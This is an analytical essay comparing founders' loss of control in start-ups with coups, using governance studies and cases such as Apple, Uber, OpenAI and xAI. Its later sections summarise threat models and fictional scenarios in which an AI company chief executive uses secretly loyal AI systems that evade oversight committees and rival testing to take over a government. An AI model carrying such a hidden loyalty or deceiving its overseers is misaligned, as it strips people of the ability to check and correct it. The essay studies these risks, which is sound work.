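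*The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman, 2017) describes how Lew Cirne lost control of Wily Technology, the software company he founded in 1997. Within about two years, the company had fifty employees and two large rounds of venture capital, and investors held three of the five board seats. The board then replaced Cirne with a more experienced chief executive, Richard Williams, who sold the company for $375 million in 2006. Cirne admitted that he could never have built so much value himself, but he regretted the decisions that had led to his replacement. He started his next company, New Relic, alone and funded it himself for as long as he could.

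The founder of Steria, an IT company, wanted to remain "master of his own destiny". He resisted taking on co-founders, refused outside investment and did not want to give employees stock. He kept his job, but the company grew much more slowly.

Successfully developing a first product can make a founder's removal more likely. A founder with a technical background is often the best person to lead that work, but the company then has to sell the product and manage several departments, which takes different skills. It also needs more money, and each new investor may ask for a board seat.

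Wasserman tested the trade-off on 6,130 American technology and life-science start-ups that answered an annual survey between 2005 and 2012. The median company was just under six years old. A founder was still chief executive in 49% of them, and founders and other insiders held a majority of the board in 21%. He scored each company from 0 to 2, with one point for having a founder as chief executive and one for having an insider majority on the board.

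Each extra point was associated with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower. The 17.1% figure comes from following over time the roughly half of companies that answered the survey more than once, and the 22.0% figure comes from comparing all the companies with one another.

Both percentages slightly overstate the loss because of how he converted them from logarithms. His equation implies that a company worth $10 million would be worth about $11.7 million with one point less of founder control. The difference is 17.1% of the lower value, but a loss should be measured against the higher value, which makes it 14.6%. The same correction reduces the other figure from 22.0% to 18.0%.

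The gap was statistically significant from the third year on, but not in companies two years old or younger. This fits Wasserman's view that founders are better suited to a company's early work than to its later work.

He measured the company's value, though, not the founder's wealth. Suppose a founder owns half of a $10 million company, a stake worth $5 million. If she gives up a point of control and her stake falls to 40% of a company now worth $11.7 million, she has about $4.7 million. The average gain is therefore too small to offset even moderate dilution. Giving up control makes a founder much richer only if the company's value grows far more than that, as Wily's did.

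The link between control and valuation may not be causal either. Following the same company over time removes the effect of anything that stays fixed, such as the quality of the original idea, but not of things that change. When a start-up's sales take off, for example, investors will pay a higher price for its shares, and those investors usually want board seats. The growth in sales therefore raises the valuation and also reduces the founder's control. Wasserman acknowledges that a company's prospects may attract investors and that investors may also improve its prospects.

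Some founders also escape the trade-off. Those who had started a company before kept more control than others, and their companies were worth more.

### Whether replacing a founder helps the company

Ewens and Marx collected data on 11,929 venture-backed companies founded between 1995 and 2008 and found that 15% had replaced at least one founder. Almost 40% of the replaced founders appear to have stayed at the company in another role.

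The 15% is lower than Wasserman's figure, which is that half of founders had left the top job by the third year, but the two studies count different things. Ewens and Marx had to identify both the founder and the replacement, and many of their companies may have failed before anyone considered replacing a founder.

In a simple comparison, companies that replaced a founder were less likely to reach an IPO or a sale. But investors often replace founders because a company is already in trouble, so those companies might have done badly anyway.

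Ewens and Marx got around this problem by using changes in the law on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to join a rival. Fourteen American states made these agreements easier or harder to enforce, at different times. Where enforcement became stricter, experienced executives found it harder to change jobs, so investors had fewer candidates and replaced fewer founders. Investors replaced more founders where enforcement became looser. These legal changes had nothing to do with how well any particular start-up was doing, so if start-ups did better where replacement had become easier, replacement was a plausible reason.

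By this method, replacing a founder made a successful IPO or an attractive acquisition more likely. The effect was larger for founders in top executive posts than for those in lower ones, and larger when the replaced founder left the company.

The method assumes that the legal changes affected start-ups' success only through the replacement of founders. This may not be true, because looser rules also make it easier for a start-up to hire engineers and for rivals to poach them. If easier hiring helped start-ups in general, the method would wrongly credit some of that benefit to replacing founders.

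The result is also an average over ordinary start-ups, in cases where replacing the founder depended on finding a good candidate. It may not apply to a founder whose staff would leave too. Ewens and Marx mention this danger, and it is why OpenAI's board lost in 2023.

### Founders with extra votes

Many of these companies went public before super-voting shares became common in technology. Adding up Ritter's yearly counts of American listings, which go back to 1980, shows how recent the change is.

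| Companies going public | Technology, dual-class | Other industries, dual-class |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1999 | 99 of 2,193 (5%) | 327 of 3,946 (8%) |
| 2000–2014 | 63 of 780 (8%) | 147 of 1,148 (13%) |
| 2015–2025 | 162 of 392 (41%) | 163 of 884 (18%) |

Until 2014, technology companies were less likely than others to have dual-class shares. In 2025, 15 of 31 technology companies had them. If the extra votes from these shares keep founders in office, the older studies would overstate how often founders now lose their jobs.

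In *Ousted*, Aran and Pollman argue that extra votes often fail to protect founders from being ousted. *Ousted* gives no rate of its own but cites an older comparison of companies that went public in the 1990s. Within five years of going public, 58% of dual-class companies and 62% of single-class companies had changed chief executives, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few dual-class companies at the time were backed by venture capital.

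*CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) studied 79 American venture-backed companies that went public with super-voting shares between 2002 and 2020. It matched each one with two single-class companies of similar size, industry and listing date, and followed the chief executives until July 2025.

| | 79 dual-class companies | 158 single-class companies |
|---|---|---|
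| Chief executive at the IPO was a founder | 89% | 42% |
| Chief executive's average share of votes after the IPO | 25.6% | 6.7% |
| Median time in office after the IPO | 5.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Chief executive resigned or the board replaced them | 38% | 39% |
| Job ended because the company was sold or delisted | 16% | 32% |

Chief executives of dual-class companies lasted about a year longer than other chief executives, but only because fewer of their companies were sold. Excluding sales and delistings, they lost their jobs about as often as the others. This may be because founders have more reason to use their votes to block a sale than to stay on as chief executive. In a sale they lose both the job and the extra votes, but if they only step down as chief executive, they can keep the votes.

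Extra votes did not make founders safe when a company did badly, either. Dual-class companies in the bottom fifth for share performance were about four times as likely to change chief executive the following year as those in the top fifth. Aran and colleagues estimate that poor performance explains 66% of departures at dual-class companies and 59% at single-class ones. But the true share at dual-class companies could be anywhere from 46 percentage points lower than at single-class ones to 56 points higher, so extra votes could still protect founders substantially.

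The study is also weak evidence about founders whom other shareholders cannot outvote, such as Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk, because only 11 of its 79 chief executives had a majority of the votes just after the IPO. Lyft, the ride-hailing company, is more typical. Its co-founders Logan Green and John Zimmer had about 48% of the votes between them when it went public in 2019, and the Council of Institutional Investors warned that other shareholders would be "virtually powerless". Four years later Green gave up the chief executive's job to an outsider and became chair. Travis Kalanick at Uber was even further from a majority.

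Adams and Ferreira studied a much larger sample, 3,290 companies that went public between 2000 and 2025. A founder was chief executive at the IPO in 47% of the dual-class companies and 38% of the single-class ones. Among companies still listed seven years later, about 75% of the founder chief executives at dual-class companies were still in the job, compared with 67% at single-class companies.

Another of their measures gives the opposite result. Among founders who had been replaced, those at dual-class companies had lasted slightly less time after the IPO, an average of 5.16 years against 5.39. Neither comparison settles the question, because the seven-year figures leave out every company that failed or was bought, and the averages leave out founders who are still in office, including any whom extra votes have protected.

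### Sunset provisions and founders who stay on

Of the 79 dual-class companies that Aran and colleagues studied, 37 had a sunset provision with a fixed date, on average 9.6 years after the IPO. Most of these companies replaced their chief executive long before that date.

| What had happened by July 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Chief executive left before the date | 21 |
| Date not yet reached, original chief executive still in office | 9 |
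| Date passed, chief executive left afterwards | 2 |
| Date passed, original chief executive still in office | 5 |

All 21 early departures came at least 2.6 years before the sunset date, so the approaching loss of votes probably did not cause them. This does not show that the provisions make no difference, because the companies had spent more than nine times as long before their sunset dates as after them, and most departures would have come early anyway. The yearly rate of departures was about 13% before the date and 12% after it. Chief executives at companies with a sunset provision also left sooner, after a median of 4.3 years, compared with 6.6 at dual-class companies without one. That difference might be chance, or companies with weaker founders might be more likely to accept a sunset.

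Founders often keep considerable power after losing the top job. Aran and colleagues traced 31 chief executives of dual-class companies who left for reasons other than a sale. On average, these executives still had 36% of the votes when they stepped down. Twenty-one kept a role at the company, 16 of them as chair. Four of the 31 later became chief executive again, about twice the rate at single-class companies, where four of 65 did.

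This helps explain why studies can seem to disagree. Aran and colleagues discuss earlier research in which nearly 88% of dual-class companies with a founder in management at the IPO still had that founder in a leadership role eight years later. That research counted chairs and directors as leaders, and counted founders as having stayed if their company was bought or delisted within the eight years. More than half of the companies had disappeared by then. A study of chief executives would count many of the same founders as having left.

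Investors in technology companies have not generally done worse where insiders kept extra votes. In Ritter's figures for 1980 to 2024, dual-class technology shares returned 42.7% on average in the three years after listing, against 19.7% for single-class ones. Wasserman's finding that founder control goes with lower company value could still be right, since he studied private start-ups. Also, founders with exceptionally promising companies can demand extra votes because investors are so keen to buy in. The dual-class companies may have done well because they were more promising, whatever the effect of the votes.

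### From several founders to one

These studies mostly follow the chief executive, not the founding team. Wasserman's 6,130 start-ups had 2.7 founders on average, and the main founder tended to keep less control when the team was larger. But Wasserman measured team size at the start and did not track who left later. Ewens and Marx identified companies that had replaced at least one founder, but not whether an investor or a fellow founder wanted the change. There is therefore little evidence on how often a team shrinks to one person or how often one founder removes another.

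xAI and Facebook each have one founder left, while all seven of Anthropic's remain, but a few famous companies aren't enough to estimate how often founders lose control. Founders' departures also don't prove that one founder pushed out another.

There is better evidence about who gains when a founder loses the top job, and it is usually not another founder. In Wasserman's sample, a founder was chief executive in 49% of companies, but insiders had a majority of the board in only 21%. So in at least 28% of the companies, a founder was running the business under a board that insiders did not control. At the dual-class companies that Aran and colleagues studied, venture capital firms together held 37% of the votes on average after the IPO, more than the chief executive did. Across both types of company, chief executives were more likely to leave where venture capital firms had more votes.

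When investors and outside directors replace a founder, they often hire a professional manager, as Wily's board did. Control then passes to the board and the investors behind it rather than to a single founder. The replacement rates are therefore weak evidence of how often one founder ends up in control, as Musk did at xAI after his co-founders left.

Wasserman's finding that half of founders lose the CEO job within three years comes from companies that needed outsiders' money and gave them board seats to get it. It does not estimate how often one member of a small group pushes out the others. Founders who did not need that money would be safer from investors but not necessarily from each other, and they might have no outside directors to settle a quarrel the way Apple's board did in 1985.

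## How company power struggles compare with coups

Studies of start-ups seldom record one founder pushing out another, so the well-known cases are still the best evidence of how it happens. In the table, the deciding resource is whatever settled the fight, such as votes, money or staff.

| Case | Who lost | Lever | Who held the deciding resource | What the loser kept | Where control ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
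| Apple, 1985 | Steve Jobs | Board decision | The directors, whom the executives obeyed | Shares worth about $120 million, and freedom to start a new company | The board |
| Facebook, 2004–05 | Eduardo Saverin | New shares issued to others | Mark Zuckerberg, who was sole director and voted Saverin's shares | About 5% of the company, after a lawsuit | One person |
| OpenAI, 2017–18 | Elon Musk | His co-founders' refusal of his terms | The researchers | His fortune, and freedom to start xAI | The nonprofit's board |
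| Uber, 2017 | Travis Kalanick | A letter from five investors | The investors | His shares, and a board seat until 2019 | An enlarged board |
| WeWork, 2019 | Adam Neumann | A rescue offer | SoftBank, which had the money | A $500 million loan to repay his credit line | Investors |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Three of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman | Threat of mass resignation | The staff, helped by Microsoft's job offers | Their careers; Ilya Sutskever later started a rival | A new board, with Altman back in charge |
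| xAI, 2024–26 | Eleven co-founders, not all against their will | Resignations, some after Musk narrowed their roles | Musk, who almost certainly had most of the votes | Freedom to join or start other companies | One person |
| Automattic, 2026 | Three directors and two senior officers | Not public, probably a shareholder majority | Probably Matt Mullenweg | Not public | Probably one person |
| Nvidia, 2026 | Jensen Huang, for eleven days | Resignation, apparently under pressure | The board, then the investors and officials who wanted him back | His shares, and eventually his job | The board |
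| Anthropic, 2026 | Nobody | A special share with 50.1% of general votes | Seven founders jointly | Not applicable | A group, alongside a trust that elects most of the board |

One person ended up in control of Facebook, xAI and probably Automattic. Zuckerberg could already cast 64% of the votes when he diluted Saverin's stake, and Musk almost certainly controlled xAI before most of his co-founders left. Where nobody had a secure majority of the votes, a board usually ended up in control.

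Neumann is the main exception, since he had a majority of the votes at WeWork and lost anyway when the company ran short of cash. Anthropic is a different kind of exception, because its seven founders have a majority but can use it only if four of them agree.

When votes did not settle a fight, people who were neither directors nor ordinary shareholders often did. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review chapter, raises the possibility that AI companies have guarded against the wrong people by weakening their shareholders, since the groups around a private AI company may threaten its mission more than its shareholders do. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft fit that description in 2023.

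Nobody in these cases went to prison or died, and most of those who lost were rich. Jobs, Altman, Huang and Mullenweg all returned to the top of their companies, three of them within eleven days.

### The logic of a coup

The boardroom fight at OpenAI was not a coup in the strict sense, because the old board acted within its legal powers. People often call such fights coups, though, and the law professors Fan and Nguyen write of a "management coup" at OpenAI.

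The political scientist Milan Svolik's work is useful for comparison with founders because *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) treats dictatorship largely as a problem of sharing power among a few people. Of the 303 authoritarian leaders he examined who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, insiders removed 205, about two-thirds, and popular uprisings removed only 32. This suggests that a dictator's colleagues are usually a greater danger to him than the public is. Svolik counts all 205 removals as coups, whether or not soldiers took part. His figures leave out rulers who died in office or left under the regime's own rules, so they don't show how often ruling groups break up.

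Svolik explains this by the fact that in a dictatorship, no independent authority can enforce a bargain between the ruler and his allies, and either side may resort to violence. The allies can hold the ruler to the bargain only by threatening to replace him, and that threat is weak because a failed rebellion is so dangerous. A ruler can therefore take slightly more power than he agreed to and hope that his allies hesitate. Each time they do, he grows stronger, and eventually he may be too strong for them to remove. Svolik thinks this is rare, because allies often stop it, but possible in every kind of dictatorship.

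Following Boix and Svolik's *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2009), suppose it takes 60% of the power in a country to govern it. A ruler with 30% needs allies, and everyone else has 70%, so they could govern without him. A ruler with 45% still needs allies, but the others have only 55% and cannot replace him. A ruler with more than 60% needs no allies. Boix and Svolik study rulers in the first position, whose allies can still rebel. They argue that councils and committees help such a ruler and his allies stay together, because regular meetings and clear rules make cheating easier to see. But a ruler will abandon these bodies once the balance of power shifts far enough in his favour.

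### Five differences between the two

The winner of a company power struggle gets senior positions, votes and command over staff, but still has to pay taxes and obey the courts, and people outside can usually stop dealing with the company. The winner of a coup gets the army, the police and the power to make law, and the country's residents can't easily opt out.

Company power struggles differ from coups in who enforces the result. If Jobs had refused to leave Apple's offices, the company could have gone to court and, if necessary, called the police. Both sides knew this, so neither had to test it. In a coup, the result depends on whom soldiers and officials choose to obey. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a conversation with Filan, Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, says he is persuaded by the argument in Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* that soldiers mainly want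 to be on the winning side. A small part of an army can therefore defeat the rest by making everyone believe that the coup has already succeeded. Plotters might seize a radio station and announce victory, or gather the senior commanders, tell them that they have all agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

Expectations about who will win matter in companies, as they do in coups. Two of Apple's senior managers kept quiet when John Sculley declared that he was in charge, whereas OpenAI's directors gave their staff good reason to think that Altman's dismissal might be reversed. Even if a court had confirmed that Altman was no longer chief executive, it could not have made 700 people keep working for his replacement.

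**What losing costs.** A failed plotter may face prison or death, while a defeated founder usually faces embarrassment and a large tax bill. This affects how often people challenge a leader, as well as what happens to them afterwards. In Boix and Svolik's model, each ally must decide whether to join a challenger without knowing what the others will do. Their assumptions lead to a simple rule, which is that an ally joins if the challenger's offer seems to be worth more than

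share of allies needed × (reward for loyalty + punishment for failure)

Suppose loyalty is worth 10 to each ally, and half of them must join for the rebellion to succeed. If an ally loses 2 when the rebellion fails, the challenger has to offer more than 6. If an ally loses 90, the challenger has to offer more than 50. Harsher punishment therefore protects the leader by making it harder for colleagues to hold him to a bargain. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, lost, and started his own company the next year, but he might have hesitated if he had expected to go to prison.

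Leaders are also more willing to step down when the consequences are mild. Kalanick could resign and remain a billionaire, whereas a dictator who expects a trial has a strong reason to stay in power.

**Whether the loser can leave or return.** Jobs, Musk and Sutskever all left and started companies in the same industry. Musk also tried to buy his way back, but in February 2025 OpenAI's board rejected a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets from a group of investors he led. According to Fortune (2025), a nonprofit board, unlike an ordinary one, has no duty to accept the best price. Musk continued to compete with OpenAI and sue it. Deposed rulers sometimes return from exile, but their successors have much more reason to prevent it, because a former ruler might come back with an army.

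Founders who agree to share power can write the agreement into a charter or contract and ask a judge to enforce it, which a dictator's allies cannot do. Benchmark objected to Kalanick's right to fill three seats on Uber's board, but it could not simply ignore that right and sued to cancel it. Courts can also protect other shareholders from a founder with a majority of the votes, as investors hope to show in the case over Meta's non-voting shares.

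Legal protection depends on what the agreement says, however. Saverin signed away his votes, and as far as is publicly known, nobody had promised xAI's co-founders a lasting say. Courts are also slow. Uber's investors, OpenAI's staff and Automattic's chief executive had all largely won their disputes before any judge ruled.

### The case for the company precedent

A superintelligent system built by a company would start out under that company's chain of command. Whoever could appoint the chief executive, dismiss engineers or close accounts would have a large advantage in controlling the system, and company law determines who has those powers. In 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman refused Elon Musk's terms for OpenAI partly because they feared that control of the company would give him control of AGI.

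The early moves could also be legal. AI 2027, a fictional forecast of how AI might develop, describes a company whose written rules for its AI seem to put the company's leaders at the top of the chain of command. The chief executive could then order the AI to make its successors secretly obey him, and the forecast suggests that this would probably not break the law. More ordinary steps, such as restricting access to the system or moving a colleague who has doubts to another project, would look like routine management. Army plotters usually can't get that far without committing a crime.

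The people would probably be colleagues, too. According to Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, a small group seizing power would tend to be close-knit and from a similar background, such as employees of an AI company. Such employees would have years of experience with boards, shares and lawyers, and probably none with armies, so under pressure they might use the corporate methods they knew.

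Company records also allow more specific predictions than the history of coups does, since Svolik's figures on dictators can't be used to tell one company from another. At SpaceX or Meta, a quarrel among senior staff would probably end with Musk or Zuckerberg still in charge, because nobody there can outvote them. At Anthropic, the outcome of a lasting quarrel would depend on which side had four of the seven founders and on what the trust's directors did.

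All these predictions assume that people will keep obeying valid votes and court orders. Courts could force every founder in the table to comply, so the cases contain no evidence about a founder whom courts could not force.

### The case for the coup precedent

Company power struggles may be mild only because the state can enforce the law against both sides. Kalanick's investors did not need to fear that he would arrest them, or he that they would confiscate his shares. Someone who controlled a superintelligent system might be able to defy a court, especially if AI could do the work of human supporters. The others in the controlling group would then be in much the same position as a dictator's allies, with no court to enforce their bargain and good reason to fear violence.

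Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case for treating this danger as a coup. It lists the leaders of AI projects alongside heads of state and generals as the most likely plotters. According to the paper, more than 200 coups succeeded through force or the threat of force between 1950 and 2010. Most took place outside stable democracies, and Davidson told Filan that mature democracies have been fairly robust against military coups. He and his co-authors are concerned that advanced AI could weaken this protection.

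Even if the first moves would be legal, that doesn't clearly favour the company precedent either. Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power one at a time. The leader might fill the courts with loyalists, then change the law to give himself more authority. Many of these steps can look lawful, and it may be hard to say when the old legal order ended. A founder who gradually collects votes, board seats and loyal managers does something similar inside a company. Executive coups may therefore be a better comparison than military coups.

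The larger stakes of controlling a superintelligent system could make compromise harder. Founders who lose a normal fight can accept money because they trust that they will be able to keep and spend it. Money would be much poorer compensation if the winner could later change who owned what. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* warns that a tiny group inside an AI company could tell its system to help it take over the American government. Even if the group had better intentions, its members might fear that giving up power would lead to a backlash and to their trial for reckless decisions, which would give them the same reason to hold on as a dictator who fears prison.

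If a superintelligent system produced enormous wealth, each member of the group controlling it could have more than they could ever use, so they would have little reason to fight over money. Control of the system would be harder to divide. A member with even partial control might use it to remove the others, and each would know this about the rest. Wealth would help prevent a power struggle only if the members could also check what each of them asked the system to do.

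The coup argument is weak on timing, because courts can still enforce their orders against Musk, Altman and Amodei. The history of coups becomes a better guide than the history of company power struggles only if courts lose that ability. Davidson thinks there are few effective checks on the chief executives of AI companies, but also that the American government could gain a lot of control over the technology if it tried, because it has a monopoly on force.

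### Two stages of one process

Company power struggles and coups may be precedents for two successive stages. First, one person or faction wins control of the company by ordinary means. Then the winner uses the company's system against the state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* includes a hypothetical example of the second stage. An AI company replaces all its employees with AI, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. The government then tries to break the company up as a monopoly. The chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones, uses the drones against key officials and declares himself acting head of state.

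Forethought presents the story as an illustration rather than a prediction, and does not describe how the chief executive became the only person giving orders, a question company history helps answer. With a majority of the votes, he could have dismissed any colleague who objected, but if he shared control with six others, he would have needed to win over or remove several of them first, and any of the six might have warned the government.

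This view fits the evidence better than either precedent alone, because the two precedents cover different situations. The companies in the table all operated under working courts, while Svolik's dictators and their allies had no independent authority above them. A group with a superintelligent system might begin under working courts and end with no independent authority above it. The important change would come when no court or government could still make the winner comply, which might be months after the last important board meeting.

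The two stages might not stay separate. Suppose three founders expect that whoever controls the company next year will be impossible to remove. They would have little reason to accept a buyout now, since selling would give up their last chance to keep any influence. They might act sooner, hide more from one another or break the law, even while the courts still worked. Sutskever and Brockman's refusal in 2017 was a mild early example of this thinking, because they did not trust Musk to give up a majority once he had it.

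If a group did seize the state, its members would have to share power, and Svolik's research suggests that they would have most to fear from one another. AI 2027 describes a similar possibility, in which a small committee that controls superintelligent AI purges some of its own members before ending democracy.

### If a government steps in first

A government might take control of the leading companies before any founder could challenge it. In one of the two endings of AI 2027, the United States merges the main AI projects into a single company, raising that company's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. An oversight committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, takes charge. The full committee must approve any change to the rules that govern the AI. Its members can also read the records of everything anyone asks the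 AI to do, so none of them can secretly use it to plot against the others.

This resembles the committees that Boix and Svolik describe and has the same weakness, since shared records would help members detect cheating but they would still need some way to punish it. In the story, some members hold back because they fear that their allies would back out and betray them. The risk that someone would alert the press or Congress also helps keep the next election mostly fair. The forecast leaves open whether the committee eventually gives up its power. As a story, it cannot show how likely these events are, but it describes a plausible way for a company struggle to become a political one.

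Government control would also bring in a new rival with advantages that no founder has. A president already commands the armed forces. Davidson pointed out that a president could also argue openly for AI that follows his orders, whereas a company's leaders would have to hide an AI's loyalty to them from the military, their staff and outside testers. He thought a carefully designed government project could be safer than the present situation, in which little restrains the companies. But he preferred several separate projects under regulation, partly because their systems could check one another.

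Milder government interventions have already affected who runs technology companies. Katsuyama (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affairs scandal and Congressional scrutiny* that Huang resigned amid scrutiny from Congress. Assurances from the Trump administration then helped him return. The attorneys general of Delaware and California kept OpenAI's foundation in control of the company's board. None of these officials had to take over a company, because the companies still needed something from the government or were subject to its courts. If officials waited until a founder had a superintelligent system, neither might still be true.

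## What advanced AI would change inside a company

Most of the founders who lost control needed something that other people could withhold, such as work, expertise, money or approval. Advanced AI could do some of that work and supply some of that expertise, which could make a chief executive harder to remove. How much harder would depend on which people the executive still needed and whom the AI obeyed.

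### Who could still refuse

OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 because the company could not run without them. AI companies may not always depend on their staff this much. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals, AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, or at least speed it up dramatically. A mass resignation would then do a company much less harm.

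Staff might have more influence for a while before that. If AI took over nine-tenths of the work at a company of 770 people, and the company kept 77 of them to direct and check the AI, each of the 77 would be harder to replace than before. But the chief executive would have far fewer people to win over, could pay each of them much more, and would have chosen who stayed.

AI could also make it easier to leave a company and start a rival. Steve Jobs left Apple in 1985 with five colleagues, and six people with good AI could do far more than six people could then. But they would need to buy AI about as good as their old employer's, and they would start a long way behind if the company kept its best system for itself.

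Rare expertise would lose value for much the same reason. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman could refuse Elon Musk's terms in 2017 because he needed researchers like them, and he would have needed them less if AI could do their research. But the ability to tell whether an AI is really doing what people asked might become more valuable. A founder without that skill would have to trust a colleague who had it, or trust the AI.

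Investors would probably gain influence at first and lose it later. While a company needs outside money and chips to build its AI, its investors and suppliers can set conditions, as SoftBank did at WeWork. A company whose AI earned enough to pay for its own expansion could ignore them. Forethought also expects rising costs to reduce the number of companies at the frontier, which would leave investors with fewer alternatives to invest in.

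AI could make the slowness of courts matter more, though it would not change what they can order. If AI progress sped up, whoever held the system might become much stronger during a six-month wait for a trial. But a full record of what each founder had asked the AI to do would give courts better evidence than anyone's memory of a meeting.

### Three ways AI could help one person take control

Forethought identifies three features of advanced AI that could make a coup easier. The table's last column applies them to a dispute among founders.

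| Risk factor | Seizing a state | Pushing out other founders |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers loyal to an institution's leaders | The plotter no longer needs soldiers and officials to agree | The chief executive no longer needs staff and managers to agree |
| Secret loyalties | The government's AI really serves somebody else | An AI that the founders think they share really serves one of them |
| Exclusive access to powerful capabilities | One group has far better planning, hacking or weapons design than anyone else | One founder gets better advice than the others, or learns first what the AI can do |

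A company could end up with loyal AI workers without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's examples, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to follow ethical limits too, but managers prevail by arguing that this would harm productivity. The AI would carry out orders that a human engineer might have refused.

A board's power over a chief executive would depend heavily on whether the company's AI obeyed the office or the person holding it. If OpenAI had run on AI workers in 2023, and they had obeyed whoever was chief executive, Altman's dismissal would probably have lasted, because work would have continued under the successor the board appointed. AI that obeys the office could therefore make a board stronger than it is now. But if the AI workers had obeyed Altman personally, the board's vote would have had no practical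 effect.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the people most likely to create one, because they have so much power over how their companies build AI. It also warns that a system with a secret loyalty could pass it on to the systems it helps to build. Founders with equal votes could then keep meeting and voting while the AI gave one of them its full help and the others worse advice.

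Exclusive access could result from reasonable safety rules. As an AI's abilities become more dangerous, the case for letting fewer people use them gets stronger. A chief executive could ask for an exemption, perhaps by arguing that he needs the best tools to do his job, and employees would find it hard to stop him. The other founders might not know how capable the system was.

These dangers reinforce one another. For example, a leader with openly loyal AI workers could more easily have them build a secretly loyal successor, and outsiders with weaker AI would find its loyalty harder to detect.

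A founder who only wanted to win a power struggle with his colleagues would need much less help from the AI than someone trying to seize a state. He would not have to control an army, and a small advantage in a close vote might be enough. But his colleagues might be among the world's best judges of AI systems and would work with this one every day, which could make them hard to deceive.

### A chief executive who needs the board less

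AI could weaken a board even if nobody wanted to deceive it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a chief executive who can take a difficult problem to either her board or an AI.

In the model, shareholders first choose the chief executive's bonus and how independent the board will be. A more independent board is more likely to dismiss her if she seems weak. She then puts effort into finding a possible deal and learns whether she can judge it herself. Without AI, she can judge it herself half the time.

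If the chief executive can't judge the deal, she can ask the board. Its advice is good, but asking shows the directors that she needed help. They then expect her to solve only a third of future problems alone, compared with half for a new chief executive, so an independent board would replace her. If she keeps quiet, the board never learns about the deal and she keeps her job, though she probably loses the bonus a good deal would have earned her.

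Shareholders want her to ask, so they have to limit the risk she takes by asking. She will ask the board only if her chance of dismissal for doing so is no higher than

(board's success rate − AI's success rate) × bonus ÷ value of keeping the job

Suppose that a chief executive values keeping her job at 100, gets a bonus of 80 if a problem is solved, and has a board that can solve half of the problems she can't. Without AI, asking the board is worth 40 to her, so she will accept up to a 40% chance of dismissal. If she has a private AI that solves a fifth of those problems, the board's advice is worth less to her, and shareholders have to choose a friendlier board to keep her consulting it. Because her job is then safer, they can also pay her less, which further weakens her reason to ask.

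The table uses the model's equations with these invented numbers.

| | Board's success rate | AI's success rate for the chief executive | Bonus | Chance of dismissal if she asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | 50% | none | 80 | 40% |
| Only the chief executive has AI | 50% | 20% | 67 | 20% |
| AI helps the board by the same amount | 70% | 20% | 67 | 33% |
| AI helps the board one and a half times as much | 80% | 20% | 67 | 40% |

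In this example, the chief executive's AI halves her risk of dismissal. She is no better off, because the cut in her pay exactly cancels the benefit of a safer job. The shareholders are worse off, because weak chief executives keep their jobs more often.

She also still consults the board in the end. Ferreira and Li stress that the damage comes from the AI being available, whether or not she uses it. Shareholders have to offer her a friendlier board to keep her from turning to the AI instead.

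AI could also improve the chief executive's judgment, as a better computer might. This would make boards friendlier too, but the company would gain overall because she would do her job better.

When directors also use AI, they give better advice, so shareholders can again choose a more independent board. But monitoring returns to its old level only if AI helps the board considerably more than it helps the chief executive. Writing for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Ferreira doubts this will happen, because chief executives use AI every day and most independent directors work part-time. An international survey cited in the paper found that top executives' use of AI rose by more than 50% in 2025.

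The model is a piece of theory, and it depends on several assumptions:

- The chief executive can use AI without the board knowing, and the company cannot stop her.
- The board still gives better advice than the AI. If the AI became better, she would have no reason to ask the board at all.
- Nobody can be certain whether the AI's answer is right before trying it.
- Shareholders choose the board to maximise profit.

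The last of these does not fit most of the relevant companies. Mark Zuckerberg and Musk can choose their own directors, so their boards are already about as friendly as they want. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a foundation and a trust, respectively, choose a majority or all of the directors, and neither exists to maximise profit. They could keep the boards independent however much AI the chief executive used. The model suggests that he might then tell the directors less.

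If AI does the work of a company's executives, the directors who are supposed to check on safety could have serious trouble finding out what is happening inside the company. In 1985 Apple's board could send Mike Markkula to interview the company's executives and find out whether Steve Jobs or John Sculley was right. If AI had done those executives' work, Markkula would have had fewer people to ask, and perhaps only the chief executive would have known what the AI had advised.

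### A scenario of a chief executive with a loyal AI

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. The chief executive of the leading AI company fears that the government will push him aside. He has private use of an AI that never refuses or records his requests, and he uses it to make the company's next systems secretly loyal to him.

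The government then sets up an oversight committee and takes away his special access, but it is too late. The committee votes on the company's decisions and believes it is in control. When some members consider taking more power for themselves, the AI talks them out of it. Rival companies suspect him and run tests, but find nothing. Over the next year or so, the AI advises nearly everyone with ambition but gives him the best advice. He ends up as the real ruler, while a president keeps the title.

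The other members of the committee don't know that they have lost, unlike Eduardo Saverin, Travis Kalanick and the other ousted co-founders, who eventually knew who had beaten them and could sue or start again.

The scenario is not evidence that any of this will happen. It assumes that one company has a commanding lead, that its chief executive wants power badly enough to break the rules, and that developers can give an AI the goals they intend. It also assumes that other people can't reliably check those goals. Members of the AI Futures Project guess that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%, provided that AI itself does not take over. The group admits that many safety researchers doubt developers will be able to give AI the goals they intend.

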